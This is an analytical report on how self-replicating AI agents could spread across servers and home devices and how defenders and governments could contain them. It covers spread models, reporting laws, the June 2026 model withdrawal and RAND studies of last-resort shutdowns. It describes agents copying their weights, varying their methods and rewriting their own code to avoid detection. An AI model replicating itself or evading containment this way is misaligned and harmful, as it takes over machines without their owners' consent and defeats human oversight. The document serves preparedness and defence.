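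Shakkottai and Srikant found a similar threshold for a patch that spreads from machine to machine. A patch that spread twice as fast as a worm like Code Red cleared it in about five hours. A patch that matched the worm's speed took about 14 hours, and the worm infected about 110,000 of 360,000 machines. The peak number of infections depends only on the ratio of the two speeds, so slowing the worm lowers the peak as much as speeding up the patch by the same factor. An AI worm that has to move a large model would be unusually easy to slow, for example by limiting very large downloads to machines that don't normally receive them.

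If cleaned machines remain vulnerable, the outbreak may settle at a steady level instead of ending. *AgentWorm* (2026) models this for instructions that spread between AI agents, where an agent that an operator has reset can catch them again. The share of agents that stay infected settles at

*1 − (removal rate / spread rate)*

In the model, each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, and operators reset 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle. About 95 per cent of agents stayed infected even with the most resistant AI model, against which 40 per cent of attacks succeeded. By the same equations, operators would have to reset more than two thirds of infected agents every cycle to end the outbreak.

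The Toronto worm could settle at a steady level in the same way, because its surviving copies can attack cleaned machines again.

Quarantine avoids reinfection by cutting a machine off until its owner has fixed it. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest restricting customers with infected machines to a list of approved websites and redirecting their other web requests to clean-up instructions. Internet providers used this method against Mirai, a 2016 botnet of home routers and cameras, and Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* says it worked very well. A provider only needs to know which connections carry the worm's traffic, not how the worm got in, so quarantine is well suited to a worm with many methods of attack, as long as its traffic is recognisable.

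### Do past incidents predict AI ones?

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that AI is "not going to do new stuff" but will change the economics between attackers and defenders. Mirai, for example, already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new type of chip, and AI could take over that work. He thinks the right response is still to patch devices, isolate them from each other and use good passwords.

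This is convincing for prevention, because the AI attacks seen so far used ordinary weaknesses, and a machine without them is hard for any attacker to enter. It is less convincing for containment, because past responders usually relied on all copies of a worm being alike. Hutchins needed only one web address to stop WannaCry from encrypting files, and GitHub could block uploads that contained signs of Shai-Hulud.

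An AI worm is harder to stop with patches when its copies can choose among several flaws. Suppose each copy would infect three machines before responders removed it. Responders would then have to protect more than two thirds of the machines to make the outbreak shrink. A single patch can do this against a worm that uses one flaw, if enough owners install it. But if the worm can exploit ten equally common flaws, and each machine has one of them, responders need to get at least seven different patches installed.

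Diagnosis may also get harder. In Palisade's tests, the agents transferred the model in several ways and set up each copy differently, so a description of one copy might not identify the next. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* warns that human analysis will become the bottleneck if attackers can produce unfamiliar tools faster than defenders can classify them. Palisade's agents varied their methods, and the Toronto agent rewrote some of its own code, without any retraining. These results suggest, contrary to Bailey's argument, that an AI botnet could change its own signature and behaviour, as some older worms could, without retraining its models.

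AI worms also have weaknesses that older worms did not. Forrester thinks the Toronto worm would probably have been easy to detect in a real company, because it moved slowly and had few ways to hide. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's researchers expect AI worms to face a trade-off between stealth and speed, because large model transfers and unusual traffic between devices can reveal them.

A worm could avoid this by using stolen accounts at commercial AI companies instead of carrying its own model, which would make it smaller and probably faster. But the AI companies could then largely shut it down by closing the accounts.

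Defenders can use AI too, as Hugging Face did to analyse its logs in hours instead of days. But this mainly shortens diagnosis, and it would not have helped OpenAI on 27 June, when responders already knew what the agents were doing. Delays in paging staff, finding whoever is in charge and accepting the disruption of a shutdown depend little on the kind of threat, so past incidents are probably a fair guide to them. But it is hard to estimate from those incidents how quickly containment would work once someone ordered it.

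Some experts think the scenario gets too much attention. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described Anthropic's report as an interesting paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood of such an outbreak is unknown but not zero. Martin's criticism is a good reason not to treat an outbreak as imminent, but it doesn't change how long responders would have if one began.

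### Why slow, hidden spread may be worse

A fast worm is hard to stop, but it is easy to notice and soon runs out of targets. Slower spread gives responders more time only if they know the worm is there. In the formula for the first alarm, 1 + *rM*, slower growth lowers *r* but better hiding raises *M*, which could be very large for household devices that nobody monitors.

If an AI worm on TV boxes doubled every three days and half of its copies would go unnoticed for a year, the first owner would probably notice something after 19 days, when there were about 85 copies. But an owner with a slow TV box is more likely to unplug it than to call an investigator. If only one in a thousand owners who noticed a problem reported it to somebody who could work out the cause, the first useful report would come after about seven weeks, when there were about 84,000 copies. In Anthropic's test a copy occupied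 15 boxes, so 84,000 copies would occupy nearly 1.3 million.

Ordinary criminals have already built a hidden network of that size. TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices* describes how the Kimwolf botnet spread through TV boxes and tablets, mostly in homes. When researchers published their findings, they did not know how the devices had been infected. Unknown parties took down the botnet's control addresses at least three times in December 2025, and each time it came back. An AI worm without central control would have no such addresses to take down.

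Slow spread can still be exponential. *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects such a network could keep growing if infected devices infected enough others. Tom's Hardware calculated that one agent would take 6,300 years to set up two million devices. If every infected device set up another every 28 hours, reaching that number would take 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Break-ins, failures and the search for targets would add time, but probably not centuries.

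A slow worm may also become more effective over time. If it survived for six months, it could try the flaws published in that time against machines that had resisted it at first. Centrum.cz argues that slowness may not help defenders much because an AI worm, unlike Mirai, is not tied to a narrow range of devices.

Once responders find a slow worm, they have more room for mistakes. If it doubles every three days, losing a day to a wrong diagnosis increases the total by about a quarter. At Palisade's pace with a 33 per cent success rate, losing the same day would multiply the total by 2,000. The slow worm would still grow 25-fold during two weeks of preparation, and in twelve weeks, the time the Conficker group needed, it would reach every device it could infect. Guan and colleagues expect the extra time to shrink as models and hardware get faster. A worm ten times as fast as theirs would reach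 half of the test network in 12 hours instead of five days.

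## How prepared governments and companies are for an AI emergency

A self-spreading AI moving at Palisade's pace, with a third of its attempts succeeding, would reach a thousand machines in 22 hours, before any of the main legal deadlines for reporting it had passed. The rules governments have adopted so far mostly require companies to report incidents, and few give anyone the power to stop one. In June 2026 the US government got a cooperative company to switch off two AI models within hours, but nobody has a comparable way to switch off an open-weight model running on hacked machines.

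### Reporting deadlines

Some reporting rules apply to AI developers and others to organisations that come under attack.

| Rule | Who must report | First deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign the code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In use, but voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (very large) models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
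| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 | In force through national laws, which were due by October 2024 |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Organisations in 16 sectors | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not yet in force |

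Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI (2025), and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that the developer must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers who don't sign the code can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2026, including by recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

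New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) points out. It starts when a developer concludes, or has good reason to think, that a serious incident has happened. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version of the law set them ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The larger fine is 0.6 per cent of yearly revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the law's stricter duties.

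The RAISE Act covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This almost certainly excludes the model that spread across four servers in Palisade's test. A common estimate of training calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. A model of that size, with 27 billion parameters, would therefore reach the threshold only after training on more than 600 trillion tokens, many times what developers normally use. If such a model started to spread, its victims would have to make the first reports.

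In the United States, most victims have no general duty to report yet. Congress passed the critical-infrastructure law in 2022, but its reporting deadlines apply only once the final rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA takes effect. CISA sent that rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. CISA estimated that the proposed version would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Neither this rule nor NIS2 covers households, so the owner of an infected TV box would not have to report it.

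### What a report can do

Reporting an incident informs the authorities but doesn't disconnect any machines. The reporting period also starts only when somebody becomes aware of the incident, and by then the threat may have been spreading for hours or weeks.

The earlier estimate for Palisade's pace puts the first alarm at 15 hours, when there are about 110 copies. If a report was due 24 hours after the alarm, there would be more than 200,000 copies by then, unless the AI ran out of targets. Slower spread makes the length of the deadline matter more. If only 6 per cent of attempts succeed, the first alarm comes at 23 copies. There would be about 110 copies when a 24-hour report was due and about 2,400 when a 72-hour report was due. A 15-day report would come long after the AI had run out of targets.

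A company can also see warning signs without concluding that it has an incident, as OpenAI did on 27 June 2026. A 72-hour reporting deadline would probably have made no difference that day, because nobody thought there was an incident to report.

Reports are more useful for connecting cases that look unrelated, such as the early signs of the SolarWinds intrusion. In November 2026 CISA began asking for more detail in its voluntary reporting form, partly to spot related attacks. Early reports also help preserve evidence. The European Commission is concerned that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and soon overwritten, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

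Authorities that receive AI safety reports also need to share them with each other. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that US states exchange these confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Without such a system, California and New York could each receive only part of the evidence about the same incident.

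### Who could stop a spreading AI

Developers, cloud companies and network operators can each interrupt a different part of an AI system. A government can order them to do so, but it usually doesn't control the equipment.

| Who acts | Measure | Against an AI on its developer's computers | Against an open-weight model on stolen machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Withdraw the model | Stops every copy | Does nothing to copies already running |
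| Cloud company | Close accounts and switch off rented machines | Removes outside machines the AI uses as a base | Stops only the copies in its own data centres |
| Network operator | Block traffic or quarantine connections | Cuts the AI off from its targets | Slows the spread if the traffic is recognisable |
| Government | Order any of the others to act | Works if the developer complies | Reaches only companies and owners under its authority |

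A website that distributes an open-weight model could take the file down, which would have hindered the agents in Palisade's tests that downloaded their weights from Hugging Face. But a running copy already has the weights and can send them to the next machine itself.

Cloud companies could do more than the table shows. Many of the servers with a suitable GPU are in their data centres, so they could switch off some of the fastest copies and leave the AI with slower hardware. They would first have to find the infected machines among those of paying customers. They could not shut down copies on household devices, which only internet providers could quarantine in large numbers.

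No single company could do all of this. Responders would need many providers in several countries to act within hours, but the Conficker group took twelve weeks to organise a similar effort.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government can act very quickly when one willing company controls the model. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter ordered the company to get an export licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use them.

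Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company announced the withdrawal the same day. The letter had arrived on a Friday evening, so the withdrawal took less than seven hours.

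That figure covers only Anthropic's compliance, not the time officials spent examining the evidence and deciding to act. Skipping review by other agencies also saved time. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that those agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Ending the restriction took much longer. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates the end of the order to 30 June, 18 days after it began. DW reports that Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Stock exchanges have rules written in advance for resuming trading after a halt, but lifting the June order depended on negotiation, and customers who had done nothing wrong lost access to the models in the meantime.

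It is also unclear how serious the danger was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It says it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government did not publish the order or its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

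The case does not show how fast the government could stop a model that was spreading, because Anthropic ran both models as a service and obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it. Closing a service to customers is easier than finding every copy of a model inside a company. OpenAI took ten days to find every copy in July. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the same letter could have stopped Anthropic from distributing it but would not have removed it from anyone's computer.

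### Last resorts

Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world (*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, 2025). Vermeer assumed an AI so threatening that extreme damage might be acceptable to stop it, but none of the three measures looked reliable.

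The most destructive option would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, many computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal walls cuts the pulse's strength to a tenth. Power grids are more vulnerable, and people would need electricity to recover. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

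The second measure is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thought could happen in three ways:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that data takes. The government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the root servers, the top level of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries. But other computers store copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
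- **Cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. A complete shutdown would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private links and satellites would still carry some data.

The extra day matters because, at Palisade's pace and with a third of attempts succeeding, the number of copies could grow about 2,000-fold before the loss of domain names had its full effect. A shutdown would also interrupt hospitals, payments and emergency services, and leave every existing copy in place. People would then have to find and remove those copies without the internet, the same problem that disconnected sites had with the Morris worm in 1988.

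The third measure is to release other software against the AI. One program might multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, while another might find and delete copies of the AI. Defenders could run the second program in large data centres, whereas the AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer considered such tools more promising than the other two measures but highly speculative, since the limits that keep a program under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the AI. The tools would also have to run on other people's computers without permission, which the law did not allow even against Conficker.

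Vermeer deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, though he expected them to be an important part of any response. An outbreak on a few hundred servers might therefore still be stoppable. His findings make early containment much more valuable, because there is no dependable fallback if it fails.

### Plans and exercises

RAND also tested how people might decide in such a crisis. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same two-hour exercise with four groups, whose members played the president's senior security advisers. At first they were told only that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and public utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

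The groups struggled most to work out who was responsible. If China had attacked, participants wanted to prepare for a military confrontation near Taiwan. If an AI was acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not do both, so if they wrongly blamed China, they might have lost the help they needed most. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

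Participants thought the government had little ability to shut down selected systems. They did not know which systems were most at risk, which companies to call or what damage a shutdown would do. They wanted a detailed plan made before a crisis, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

These opinions come from a role-playing exercise in which only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. Most of the others were researchers. The scenario also allowed a generous amount of time, since a week passed between its two halves and a fast-spreading AI could run out of targets much sooner. But current officials took part, and the groups would probably have mentioned a ready-made plan if they had known of one.

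A separate RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found similar gaps among AI developers. It concluded that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk and that no clear threshold existed for starting an emergency response. Governments and companies did not agree on which warning signs to look for. OpenAI has since adopted its own threshold, the 30-minute rule for severe alerts, but it applies only within OpenAI.

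### Proposals and objections

Somani and colleagues want developers to write down who must act at each level of danger and to practise these responses regularly. They also recommend mandatory reporting to governments, protected channels for employees who raise concerns, and closer coordination between companies and national authorities. Participants in the RAND exercises suggested arranging for AI companies' specialists to help the government at short notice.

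Sharing contacts would probably take the least work of these ideas. A direct line between security teams might have shortened the four days OpenAI and Hugging Face took to connect their cases in July. Drills take more staff time, but they can reveal problems in a written plan. Britain's health department had a plan before WannaCry but had not tested it locally.

Proposals to give governments the power to shut down AI systems are more contentious. Infobae reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is considering whether to require kill switches that could isolate or turn off an advanced model that is out of control. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that the June order met none of those conditions.

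One objection to shutdown powers is that a government that can switch off a dangerous model can also threaten to do so to pressure a company it dislikes. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the June order as an unprecedented use of export law and reports that it worried developers and their customers. Some participants in RAND's exercises raised civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in large numbers of connected products. Others suggested building the switches physically into the machines. That would make them harder for an attacker to misuse remotely, but somebody might have to visit each machine, which is far too slow for an outbreak.

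Governments could also shut down models by mistake. Anthropic warned that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, companies could hardly release new models. Shutdown orders could do less damage if they expired after two or three days unless a court or a minister renewed them. They would still cover the first day, when a delay does the most harm, and after a mistaken order customers would lose access for days instead of weeks. The shutdown power would need to cover cloud companies and internet providers as well as developers, or it would be useless against an open-weight model.

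CISA's reporting rule is among the mildest measures, yet it fell behind schedule, partly because companies objected to the paperwork and to its overlap with other rules. In early 2025, RAND asked 24 US experts to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes. According to RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, they had limited hope that most would be practical or desirable, and they grew more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The events of June and July 2026 may since have changed some of their minds.

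Some preparations reduce the harm without requiring anyone to decide quickly. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, recommend giving essential services backups that work without computers. They also recommend research into defensive AI and efforts to keep AI cyberweapons away from criminals and terrorists. Manual controls at a waterworks could keep the water running while responders looked for the remaining copies of an AI, though they would not slow its spread. The controls are expensive to maintain and staff have to practise using them, so an operator that has never had a serious attack may see them as a waste of money.
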